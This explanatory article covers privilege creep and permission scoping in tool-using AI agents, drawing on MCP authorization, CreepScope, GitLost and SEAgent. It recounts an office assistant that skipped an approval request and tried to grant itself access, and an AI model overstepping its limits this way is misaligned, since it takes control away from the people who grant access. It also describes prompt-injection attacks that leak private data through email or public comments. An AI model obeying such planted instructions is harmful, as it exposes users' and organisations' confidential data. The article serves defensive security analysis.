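# Privilege creep in tool-using AI agents, and what a fixed scope per session would require

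## What permissions does an AI agent hold, and what is privilege creep?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or send a message. A tool works only if somebody has given the agent permission to use it. Privilege creep occurs when an agent gains or keeps permissions that its current task doesn't justify. Security teams first used the phrase for staff accounts, because people change jobs over the years and keep their old access. An agent can accumulate excess permissions in minutes, while reading text that strangers wrote.

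### How an agent acts on other systems

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how that text leads to actions. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs and outputs. The model decides when to call one and emits a structured request. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to produce its next request. The loop continues until the model answers without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that some tools run in the developer's own application and others, such as web search, run on the provider's servers. In both cases software, not the model, performs the operation, and a developer can write that software to reject a request.

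When an agent calls a tool, its software sends a request to a service, such as an email provider or a customer database, along with a credential, usually a secret key or a token. The service looks up what the credential allows and accepts or rejects the request accordingly. It never receives the user's original instruction, so it cannot distinguish a call that serves the task from one that does not. If the token permits deletion, a request to delete succeeds. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), which introduces a test environment called GrantBox, states that whoever delegates tool calls to an agent also grants it the privileges those tools need.

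### The weekly digest: permission, scope, session and ceiling

Take a user who types: "Summarize this week's support tickets and email the digest to my manager." Her agent has connections to the ticket system and to email. It also has connections to file storage, chat search and customer records, because she set those up for other work. A run that goes well takes two tool calls. The model requests a ticket search with the week's dates, the software returns the tickets, the model writes the digest, and a second request sends it to the manager (assuming that the software already holds the manager's address). The connections allow a great deal more than that:

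| Connected tool | What the connection allows | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Read, edit and close any ticket | Read the tickets from this week |
| Email | Read the mailbox, send to anyone, delete | Send one message to the manager |
| File storage | Read, change and share any file | Nothing |
| Chat search | Search every channel the user can see | Nothing |
| Customer records | Read and change any record | Nothing |

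The first two entries in the right-hand column are permissions in a strict sense: each is the right to perform one operation with one tool on a stated resource, within stated limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, a method for measuring how long an agent's rights stay usable, write a permission in much the same way, as a tuple:

*p* = (tool, operation, resource, scope)

The fourth element of their tuple is the limit on a single permission, whereas an agent's scope is the set of all the permissions it can use at a given moment. The tuple does not include time. Yu and colleagues treat time as a matter of state, meaning that a permission stays in the usable set until the software withdraws it, if it ever does.

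A task is what the user asked for, and a step is one tool call within it. A session is one continuous run of the agent and may include several tasks. For example, after the digest has gone out, the user may ask the agent to find a contract in file storage. The permissions in the table are static, meaning that somebody set them when connecting the agent and they don't change with the user's requests. The agent's scope is therefore the whole middle column throughout the session.

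A more careful design would begin with permission only to read tickets and add permission to send when the digest is ready. Because the scope then changes during the session, the design needs a second boundary, the ceiling, which is the largest scope the session may ever reach. Nothing inside the session can raise it. If the ceiling for the digest session excludes customer records, no request by the model and no text in a ticket can give the agent access to them, however plausible the reason. The session has no effective ceiling if the agent can obtain any connection by asking a busy user to click "allow".

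### Least privilege, ambient authority and capabilities

The principle of least privilege, which long predates AI agents, addresses the gap between those two columns. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Textbook versions add that a program that needs extra rights for one action should give them up as soon as the action is complete. An agent that has the permissions in the middle column of the table violates the principle from the start, and one that acquires a right for a single step and then keeps it violates the textbook addition.

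A system can meet the principle's target only if it can identify which job a request belongs to, and most systems cannot. On an ordinary computer, a program names a file and an operation, and the operating system checks who is running the program. If that user may open the file, the program may open it for any purpose. The operating system usually checks an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as a list of the principals (users or other accountable entities) authorized to use an object. Such authority is ambient, meaning that it comes from the program's surroundings and the program uses it just by naming an object. Most agents work the same way. The software attaches the same email token to every email request, whether the request is for the digest or a message to a stranger.

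Capabilities are the main alternative. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary a capability is an "unforgeable ticket", and a program that presents it thereby proves its right to the object named on it. The ticket identifies the object and authorizes the access in one go. A program with tickets for two files cannot reach a third by guessing its name. (Papers on AI agents, *CreepScope* among them, often write "capability" where they mean simply a permission or a tool, with no ticket involved.)

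### The confused deputy

The case for capabilities rests in good part on an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told it as a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on the use of language features in its own file, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in its home directory. The company kept its billing information in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

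Hardy also describes how the staff tried to fix the problem. The compiler could not reject all names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting (SYSX)BILL by name would not have been enough, because there were other sensitive files and new ones kept arriving. The staff added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by stating whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

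He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. With capabilities, the compiler holds one ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

An agent is this kind of deputy because it has broad authority of its own and acts on requests from others. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's national cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. An organization lets an agent write across the file system so that it can install software patches. An insider with no special rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the file system lets it delete the logs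 because it has permission to do so.

Hardy's compiler took a file name from its user, but an agent's model takes in whole documents, any of which may contain instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent, only a way to get text into a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will retrieve. In the digest task, anyone who can file a support ticket can do this. A ticket might end with a line telling the assistant to look up another client's record and email it to an outside address. If the model complies, the email service receives a valid token and sends the message.

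Such attacks often succeed in tests. GrantBox connects agents to ten real tool servers and tests them on 50 cases of attempted privilege hijacking. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* reports an average success rate of 90.55% against ReAct agents, which choose each step as they go, and 79.05% against agents that plan first. The cases were built to succeed, and the rates don't measure how often working agents are attacked, but they make it unwise to rely on the model to refuse.

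Capabilities would solve only part of this problem. Hardy's remedy works because the compiler's code determines in advance which capability goes with which output. In an agent, the model makes that choice at each step, from a context that contains the user's words alongside the ticket's text. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every documented attack on tool use to this one property, that tool outputs enter the planning context with nothing marking them as less trusted. A single author did the coding, so the "every" deserves some caution. A capability that allowed only one message to the manager would stop the client's record from being sent to an outside address, but it would not stop the model from writing something false in the digest.

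### Three meanings of privilege creep

People who write about privilege creep in agents have at least three different things in mind, and the digest can illustrate each of them.

An agent may gain permissions as it works. Suppose the software withholds access to file storage until the user approves it. One of the tickets refers to a shared document, so the agent asks for access. The user agrees, and the agent's scope expands.

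Yu and colleagues use "privilege creep" only for a capability that stays reachable after the last step that justified it. For example, an agent may still have access to file storage after it has read a document and sent the digest, and the user has moved on to arranging a meeting. They distinguish this from authority that is available too early, such as the right to send email while the agent is still searching tickets, and authority that the task never needs, such as access to customer records. The distinction is useful because, in their controlled replays, the amount of authority left over after use was the same whether the software granted a task's permissions all at the start or one by one.

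Permissions that haven't changed can also allow more in combination than they do separately. It is sensible for a support agent to read customer records and to send email. But an agent that can do both can send the customer list out of the company, although nobody approved that and no permission was added or kept too long. Chu calls this semantic privilege escalation, a sequence of individually authorized calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended authorization.

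The literature's terms do not match these distinctions. Chu defines "capability creep" as the accumulation of permissions across tool calls, which is growth in scope, but explains it by the combined effect of calls that were authorized all along, which requires no growth. ASD's ACSC uses "scope creep" for grants that are too broad from the design stage, which also involves no growth. Its example is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, uses "authority drift" for a footprint that expands past what was originally approved as developers connect an agent to more systems. A figure for creep in one of these senses therefore cannot be used as a figure for another.

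Fixing an agent's scope at the start of a session prevents any permissions from being added later. It also limits leftover permissions, because nothing outside the fixed set can linger and the set should lapse when the session ends. Within the session, though, the agent can still read tickets after it has finished the last one, unless the software also withdraws permissions along the way. A fixed scope has no direct effect on combinations of permissions. If the set includes both customer records and unrestricted email, the agent could still leak the records, and fixing the scope helps only to the extent that it leaves fewer permissions to combine.

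### Years for an employee, minutes for an agent

Privilege creep in staff accounts is slow. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, describes how somebody moves to a new role or joins a temporary project and keeps access long after they stop needing it. Companies have procedures for this that apply when a person joins, changes position or leaves.

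Agents can also accumulate access slowly, and those procedures tend to miss them. For example, a team gives a pilot agent access through an existing service account to show that it is useful, the pilot goes into production, and the original token stays active. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* adds that an agent may inherit its creator's permissions and keep running after that person has changed jobs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by 1Password, which sells credential management. In that survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that stays live after the task ends. Such standing access is valuable to attackers. Kovalsky recounts that in August 2025, attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases,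 and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations.

Scott nonetheless regards creep in agents as a different problem from creep in human accounts, mainly because agents raise access decisions that nobody foresaw at deployment. An agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and it may create another agent for part of a task. Agents also act quickly, which makes the problem harder to catch. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests for people to approve. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, which nobody had told it to do. This is a single anecdote about an attempt, not a completed grant, but an access review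 held every few months would have come long after the session ended.

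## How does an agent's scope grow during one session?

An agent's scope can be too wide before its first tool call, and it can widen while the agent works. Both can happen with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of the ticket system. An MCP client is the part of the agent's software that connects to servers and passes them the model's calls.

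### Too much from the first step

Many remote services that agents call use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on her account without giving it her password. After she approves the request on a consent screen, an authorization server issues the application a token. The token carries OAuth scopes, which are labels such as "files:read" that each stand for a group of permissions.

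The client has to decide which OAuth scopes to request, often with little information. When it first contacts a server without a token, the server refuses the request and can name the OAuth scopes the client needs. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that covers access to remote servers, the client should request exactly those. If the server names none, the client should request every OAuth scope on a list that the server publishes. The list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a developer can put every OAuth scope on it, which the Model Context Protocol's security guide counts among the common mistakes. The guide defends the fallback because general-purpose clients have too little information about each service to choose. It leaves the user and the authorization server to remove OAuth scopes that aren't needed, though a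 user who wants her digest is unlikely to remove many.

*The OAuth Scope Your Agent Acquired Across Chained Tool Calls*, a blog post, describes agent frameworks that go further and obtain one token at the start for every tool in their catalog. An MCP token cannot cover tools on different servers, because each server must reject tokens meant for another. But the agent's software can hold one token per server, which gives the agent much the same total access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools loaded can do everything that any of those tools can do. In the digest session, that means everything in the middle column of the table, even if the access is split across five tokens.

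Often there are no OAuth scopes to choose from. MCP makes authorization optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine normally take their credentials from the local environment. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, although most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. Another 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, so the agent gets whatever rights the token or key carries. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth, which a client needs in order to follow MCP's procedure for requesting a few scopes at first and more later.

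### OAuth scopes added on demand

That procedure is fairly new. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists incremental consent among the additions of November 2025, and the July 2026 revision spells out what a client should do. The specification's name for it is step-up authorization. Suppose that the client has a token with "tickets:read", and the user, having seen her digest, asks the agent to close two duplicate tickets:

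1. The model requests the call and the client sends it. The server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error, which names the OAuth scopes that the call needs, here "tickets:write".
2. The client takes all the OAuth scopes it has requested from this server so far and adds the new ones.
3. The client starts a new authorization for the combined set, "tickets:read" and "tickets:write".
4. With the new token, the client retries the call. It should stop after a few failures.

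The second step answers the question of whether a client ends up with the union. If *R* is the set of OAuth scopes the client has requested so far and *C* is the set named in the refusal, the next request is for

*R* ∪ *C*

The client then holds the union for that server if the authorization server grants it, though the security guide allows the authorization server to issue only a subset. A client can also depart from the rule, which is a "should" and not a "must". But none of the four steps removes an OAuth scope, so a client that follows them can only request the same set or a larger one. After the agent has closed the duplicates, the token still lets it edit tickets while it works on the user's next request. Read literally, the rule also has the client request again any OAuth scopes that the authorization server has refused, because the client adds to the scopes it previously requested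 and not to those it received.

The union rule fixes a fault that Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. His company, WunderGraph, built a server that required a different OAuth scope for each tool. The test client obtained "employees:read" and read a list of employees, then tried to change a record, which required "employees:write". MCP's official TypeScript library requested only the new scope and overwrote the old one, so the new token could write but no longer read. The next read failed, the library swapped the scopes again, and the browser kept opening for a new authorization in an endless loop.

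The specification at the time expected servers to repeat the OAuth scopes that the client already had. Soormally objected that a server would then have to track each client's history, and that under the underlying OAuth standard it should name only the scopes the current request needs. He proposed that clients accumulate the scopes instead, as they do in the July 2026 text. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects the change to long-running work, in which an agent may need more privileges as new information comes in. The rule serves that purpose well, but there is no corresponding rule for giving privileges back when the work no longer needs them.

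After a single refusal, an agent can also gain more scope than the refused call requires. The specification calls for servers to name the minimum for the operation, but the Model Context Protocol's security guide recommends including related OAuth scopes that "commonly work together" to avoid repeated prompts. When an agent tries to close a ticket, a server that follows the guide might also request rights to edit and reassign tickets.

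The procedure also sets no limit on scope beyond what the authorization server and the user will approve. It starts whenever the server refuses a call for lack of an OAuth scope. Because the model chooses the calls, an instruction hidden in a support ticket can start it. If the model follows the instruction and calls a tool outside its scope, the client should respond by requesting more scope, and the user sees a consent screen that looks like any other.

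An agent can keep using a permission long after the user granted it. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary OAuth scope three hours earlier, when she connected the server. The token is still valid, so the request goes through, and MCP gives the server no standard way to check whether she is still at her desk.

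Not all clients support step-up authorization. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that it offered no way to add consent during a session, so he had to log out and start again. One bug report doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests why a developer might prefer to request every permission at the start.

### Tools that appear mid-session

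The user can connect another server during a session, and an already connected server can change what it offers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the server notifies the client when its list of tools has changed, and the client fetches the new list. A code editor might use this to offer different tools for different types of file.

A server can add a tool without requiring a new OAuth scope. For example, the ticket server might add a tool that exports the full ticket history to a spreadsheet, and accept "tickets:read" for it. The agent could then export the history with its existing token, so no consent screen would appear. The user agreed to the scope by name, but the server's developer decides which operations it covers.

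A prompt before each call would at least bring the new tool to her attention. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), applications that run MCP clients ask the user to confirm every tool call by default. Some also have a setting that lets all tools from all configured servers run automatically. A user who turns it on to get her digest without interruptions also approves, in effect, the tools of any server she adds later.

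Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that, as of the July 2026 revision, clients get notices of a changed tool list only if they opt in. The revision also removes sessions from the protocol, so every request stands on its own. To give each session a fixed scope, the software that runs the agent therefore has to record where the session begins and ends and which permissions belong to it.

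Servers also accumulate permissions over months. Microsoft's *MCP02* describes how new features bring additional OAuth scopes and roles, which developers seldom revisit when they remove the features. As a result, a session next year may start with more permissions than the same session would today.

### How CreepScope counts excess permissions

The MCP specification shows how a scope grows but gives no way to compare one design with another. CreepScope supplies one. Yu and colleagues divide a workflow into *T* steps, each a tool call, and compare what the agent could do at each step with what the step needs. In slightly simplified notation, they use six sets of permissions:

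- *P*(*t*): what step *t* needs
- *F*(*t*): what step *t* or any later step needs, that is *P*(*t*) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*T*)
- *H*(*t*): what the steps before *t* needed
- *G*(*t*): what somebody has explicitly granted
- *A*(*t*): what the agent can reach just before call *t*
- *X*(*t*): what the agent actually uses

In a real deployment, *A* can be larger than *G* because a cached login or another agent's credentials can give an agent access that nobody granted it. An auditor would have to reconstruct *A* from active tokens, cached sessions and the state of the access-control software. Yu and colleagues' simulator has no such extra sources of access, so the two sets are equal in their results.

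Capability-step exposure (CSE) is the total excess. It counts one unit for each unnecessary permission at each step:

CSE = Σₜ |*A*(*t*) ∖ *P*(*t*)|

Stale-after-use exposure (SCE) counts only permissions that an earlier step needed and no remaining step does. It is Yu and colleagues' direct measure of privilege creep:

SCE = Σₜ |(*A*(*t*) ∖ *F*(*t*)) ∩ *H*(*t*)|

They count permissions that no step ever needs separately, as Σₜ |*A*(*t*) ∖ *F*(1)|. Whatever remains of the CSE consists of permissions that a later step will use, which the agent holds too early. Residual privilege debt (RPD) is what the agent can still reach when the workflow is over:

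RPD = |*A*(*T* + 1)|

Yu and colleagues apply these measures to four regimes. Full Access gives the agent every permission in the domain throughout. Static Task Scope grants *F*(1), every permission the task will need, at the start and keeps it to the end. Monotonic On-Demand starts with no permissions and adds what each step needs, so *A*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − 1) ∪ *P*(*t*). This is the same operation as MCP's union rule. Step Lease grants *P*(*t*) for each step and withdraws it as soon as that step ends.

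In a simple three-step workflow, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission, *r*, *c* and *m* respectively.

| Step | Needs | Excess under Static Task Scope | Excess under Monotonic On-Demand | Excess under Step Lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r* | *c* and *m*, early | None | None |
| 2 | *c* | *r*, stale; *m*, early | *r*, stale | None |
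| 3 | *m* | *r* and *c*, stale | *r* and *c*, stale | None |
| CSE | | 6 (3 early, 3 stale) | 3 (all stale) | 0 |
| RPD | | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the total excess by eliminating early permissions. The stale part doesn't change, because the agent has no use for the permission to read after step 1, regardless of when it was granted. The same is true of longer tasks. If each of *T* steps needs one permission of its own, a fixed task scope produces *T*(*T* − 1) units of excess and on-demand granting produces half as many, all of them stale. For a task of seven steps, the totals are 42 and 21. Excess therefore grows roughly with the square of a task's length, which is a reason to worry more about long sessions than short ones.

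### Twelve workflows and one small model

Yu and colleagues ran the four regimes on 12 workflows of four to seven steps, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. The sequence of calls was the same every time, with no model choosing them. These are the means per workflow, with the early part obtained by subtraction:

| Regime | CSE | Early | Stale | Never needed | RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
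| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the scope to the task removes more than three quarters of the excess under Full Access, and all the removed permissions are ones the task never needs. The size of that reduction depends on how many permissions Yu and colleagues listed for each domain, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate for real systems. The figures for the two middle regimes follow from the formulas above, given equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps. The replay shows that the software computes the measures correctly, which is all they claim for it. It provides no evidence about how much excess permission working agents have.

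They also tried one workflow with a live model, Qwen2 7B, which is small enough to run locally. In a simulated mail system, the model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 episodes, the delivery receipt for the approved message contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to obey every time. The second message went out in all 9 episodes under the three regimes that keep permissions. Under Step Lease, the software refused the call in all 3 episodes, and the model went on to archive the original. The model completed the required actions in all 24 episodes.

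The model obeyed the injected instruction in nine out of nine runs, but this is limited evidence because the three runs in each condition produced identical sequences of actions. All the runs also used the same model and the same instruction, so we can't infer much about how often a more capable model would obey. The refusal under Step Lease is more general because it didn't depend on the model's judgment.

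However, Step Lease looks up what each step needs in an answer key, which no deployed system has. The authors wrote both the workflows and the key, and they call the result an upper bound. In practice, a lease would need another way to find out what a step requires. The other task-based regimes use the same key, so they also look better than they would in service, where a server may ask for several OAuth scopes when the call needs only one. The workflows are also unusually tidy, with no branches or retries and no step that needs a permission an earlier step has used. A real agent might send the digest, notice that it has missed a ticket and go back to the ticket system. Under a lease, it would have to obtain read permission again, perhaps with another prompt to the user.

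The mail test doesn't show whether withdrawing the permission was necessary. The software checked only the name of the operation, not the recipient. Permission to send only to the approved recipient would also have stopped the second message, even if the agent had kept that permission until the end of the session. Withdrawal also might not have helped if the hidden instruction had been in the first message the agent read and had told the model to put the outside address on the approved reply. The agent has permission to send at that step, so a check on the operation's name would let the message through.

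## How can permitted tool calls combine into something nobody permitted?

When an agent loses a permission, it keeps the data it obtained with that permission. Suppose the digest agent works under Step Lease, the regime that ends each permission with its step. In one step the agent reads a customer record, and the software then withdraws the permission to read. The record stays in the model's context, so in a later step, when the agent has permission to send email, it can paste the record into the message. The agent never had both permissions at once, and each call was within its scope at the time.

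### Why a check on single calls misses the combination

Chu also puts the definition of semantic privilege escalation into symbols. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the agent's tool calls, and let ∘ mean that one call follows another. The escalation occurs when

effect(*a*ᵢ) is authorized for every *i*, but effect(*a*₁ ∘ *a*₂ ∘ … ∘ *a*ₙ) exceeds the intended authorization

In the running example, *a*₁ reads the customer records and *a*₂ sends an email. If *a*₂ takes its text from the result of *a*₁ and its address from a line hidden in a support ticket, the two calls together export the records. The attack works without a software flaw, and Chu points out that access control that evaluates each call separately cannot detect it.

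Inspecting each call more closely does not solve the problem. An agent might request an email to a supplier that reads "The renewal price is $40,000." The user could have dictated that sentence in one session, while in another the agent took the figure from a confidential record. The two requests are identical, so a check based only on the request, even one that covers every argument, including the recipient and the full text of the message, must either block the user's own message or allow the confidential figure to be sent.

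Fixing the scope doesn't help either, because a scope determines which calls the agent may make, while the harm depends on the data passed between them. Removing either permission would prevent the export, but an agent that answers customers' questions about their accounts needs both.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

Researchers demonstrated such a combination on a commercial product in July 2026. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which may be public or private. Its Agentic Workflows feature starts an agent when something happens in a repository, for example when somebody is assigned an issue (a posted bug report or request). Levi (2026), in *GitLost*, describes a test by Noma Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents. Three permissions met in the workflow:

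- It could read the title and body of an issue, which an outsider could open in a public repository.
- It could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.
- It could post a comment on the issue, where anyone could read it.

The researchers opened an issue that contained instructions for the agent. The agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. The agent's scope did not grow during the run. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that no person approves the agent's actions beforehand.

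GitHub had expected attacks of this general kind. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described isolation, logging and constrained outputs as the feature's defenses, and GitHub's published threat model for the feature includes the abuse of legitimate channels for unintended actions. But this workflow's permitted outputs included comments. Levi also reports that GitHub's guardrails against such leaks failed after the researchers tried several wordings.

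The demonstration involved only one private README, from what looks like a test repository, and it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen a company's data this way. Microsoft (2026) did find attempted prompt injections in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. It advises defenders to treat a workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or outside communication.

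Levi presents GitLost as a vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. The second description has some merit, because a workflow that answers public issues rarely needs to read every private repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that confines a workflow to a single repository. Least privilege would therefore have prevented this leak, but it would not protect a workflow that has to consult a private repository to answer a public question.

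Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) discusses a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server and names the "lethal trifecta" behind it: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Checking for these three is a useful test of a proposed scope if it covers the whole session, since the lease example above shows that the agent doesn't need all the permissions at the same time.

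### How SEAgent checks the path to a call

If a check on single calls is too narrow, the software has to remember what came before. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a monitor called SEAgent that does so. They begin with a definition of privilege escalation that differs from Chu's. For a user's request *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that fulfills it. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action τ such that

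τ ∉ *T*(*q*)

An action is a tool call with all its arguments, or a message to another agent. Emailing the digest to the manager belongs to *T*(*q*), but emailing it to a stranger does not, even if the same permission covers both. The definition cannot be used directly as a test, because nobody has *T*(*q*) in advance. Ji and colleagues attribute it to an oracle, so it has the same status as CreepScope's answer key. SEAgent looks for suspicious flows of information instead.

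Their model of an agent system consists of users, agents, tools and document databases that agents search for background. An agent receives a user's query, a tool's result or a retrieved document, adds it to its context, and responds with tool calls, messages to other agents or an answer. A round begins with a query and ends when no agent makes a further call. An attacker can enter through any of these exchanges and, in a system with several agents, can also supply an untrustworthy agent. In this model, the tools are sound and an agent oversteps only when hostile input prompts it. That leaves out agents that overstep on their own initiative, like the office assistant that tried to change a permission because a deadline was near.

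During a round, SEAgent maintains a directed graph. Users, agents, databases and individual tool calls are its nodes, and each arrow marks a flow of information. The export of customer records produces this path:

user → agent → read_records → agent → send_email

SEAgent adds the email call to the graph before the tool runs and compares the graph with its policies. One of them concerns exactly this case:

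| Part of the policy | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | `deny` | Block the call |
| Path | `tool:$A -> * -> tool:send_email` | Information from some tool A has reached an email call by any route |
| Rule | `A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND A.sensitivity=="HIGH"` | Tool A returns personal data and has the highest sensitivity level |

The rule refers to labels attached to each tool beforehand. They record whether a tool acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; and whether its results are trustworthy or personal. Labels keep the number of policies down. A test suite with 80 tools has 6,320 ordered pairs, but Ji and colleagues used only four policies. Besides the rule above, one policy stops unfiltered outside information from leading to a sensitive write or execute operation, and two similar policies cover untrusted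 databases and untrusted agents.

SEAgent checks the more specific policies first and applies the first one whose path and rule both match. A policy can deny the call, allow it or ask the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead. This default avoids interrupting ordinary work, but someone has to foresee each dangerous flow. The four policies would not stop an agent from reading trusted customer records and mistakenly publishing them through a file-sharing tool, because the privacy policy names only email.

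At the end of each round, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context. If the graph persisted, a web search from an earlier task could make a later, unrelated call look like an attack. If only the context persisted, an instruction from that search could influence the later call without appearing in the graph. A memory component restores the past items that a new request needs, along with their connections.

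### What SEAgent blocked and what it cost

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that runs each tool in its own compartment under a central planner. They measured attacks on two suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and false positives (harmless tasks that a defense flags as attacks) on a third, API-Bank. Ranges in the table cover the categories within a suite:

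| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks: injected harmful actions (InjecAgent) | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks: injected data theft (InjecAgent) | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks: poisoned database (extended InjecAgent) | 50–80% | 43–55% via the planner, 3–6% via a compartment | 0% |
| Successful attacks: AgentDojo overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
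| False positives: tasks with one tool | n/a | 5.26% | 0% |
| False positives: tasks with two tools | n/a | 18.31% | 0% |
| False positives: tasks with three or more tools | n/a | 5.88% | 5.13% |

The zeros depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Ji and colleagues also wrote the policies with these classes of attack in mind. For lack of a large benchmark, they used only case studies to test attacks that pass from one agent to another. They counted false positives on a different suite from the attacks, so the results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same policies would have stopped.

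The checks took about 3 to 6 milliseconds in tests with several agents. The memory component added more overhead. On API-Bank's short conversations, it raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about a third and the average running time from under 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. In longer exchanges among several agents, it reduced token use by 32% to 39% because the agents no longer carried their full history. However, those exchanges ran with labeling and policy enforcement switched off, so they measure the system's overhead but not how much work it would block.

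### Labels that travel with the data

SEAgent assigns labels to tools, so everything the email tool returns has the same label, whether it is a newsletter or next quarter's sales figures. Information-flow control instead labels the data and keeps those labels attached as the agent uses it. The idea is much older than AI agents, and two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied it to them.

CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model processes untrusted text but cannot change the plan. An instruction in a support ticket therefore cannot add a call, but it may still change a call's arguments. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right two calls, but an attacker had altered the message,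 and the door system granted access to the attacker's ID. CaMeL also tracks where values come from, so whether such an attack succeeds depends on whether a policy forbids taking the ID from a message of doubtful origin.

FIDES is a Microsoft research project on labels of this kind, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method. The software labels every piece of data for integrity (whether it is trustworthy) and confidentiality (who may read it), and passes the labels on to anything derived from that data. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the call's destination and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The engine doesn't rely on the model's judgment, but it works only if no call can bypass it, a property called complete mediation.

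The rule for passing labels on is cautious. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. If the sources have the reader lists *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ, the result may go only to people on all of them:

readers = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₖ

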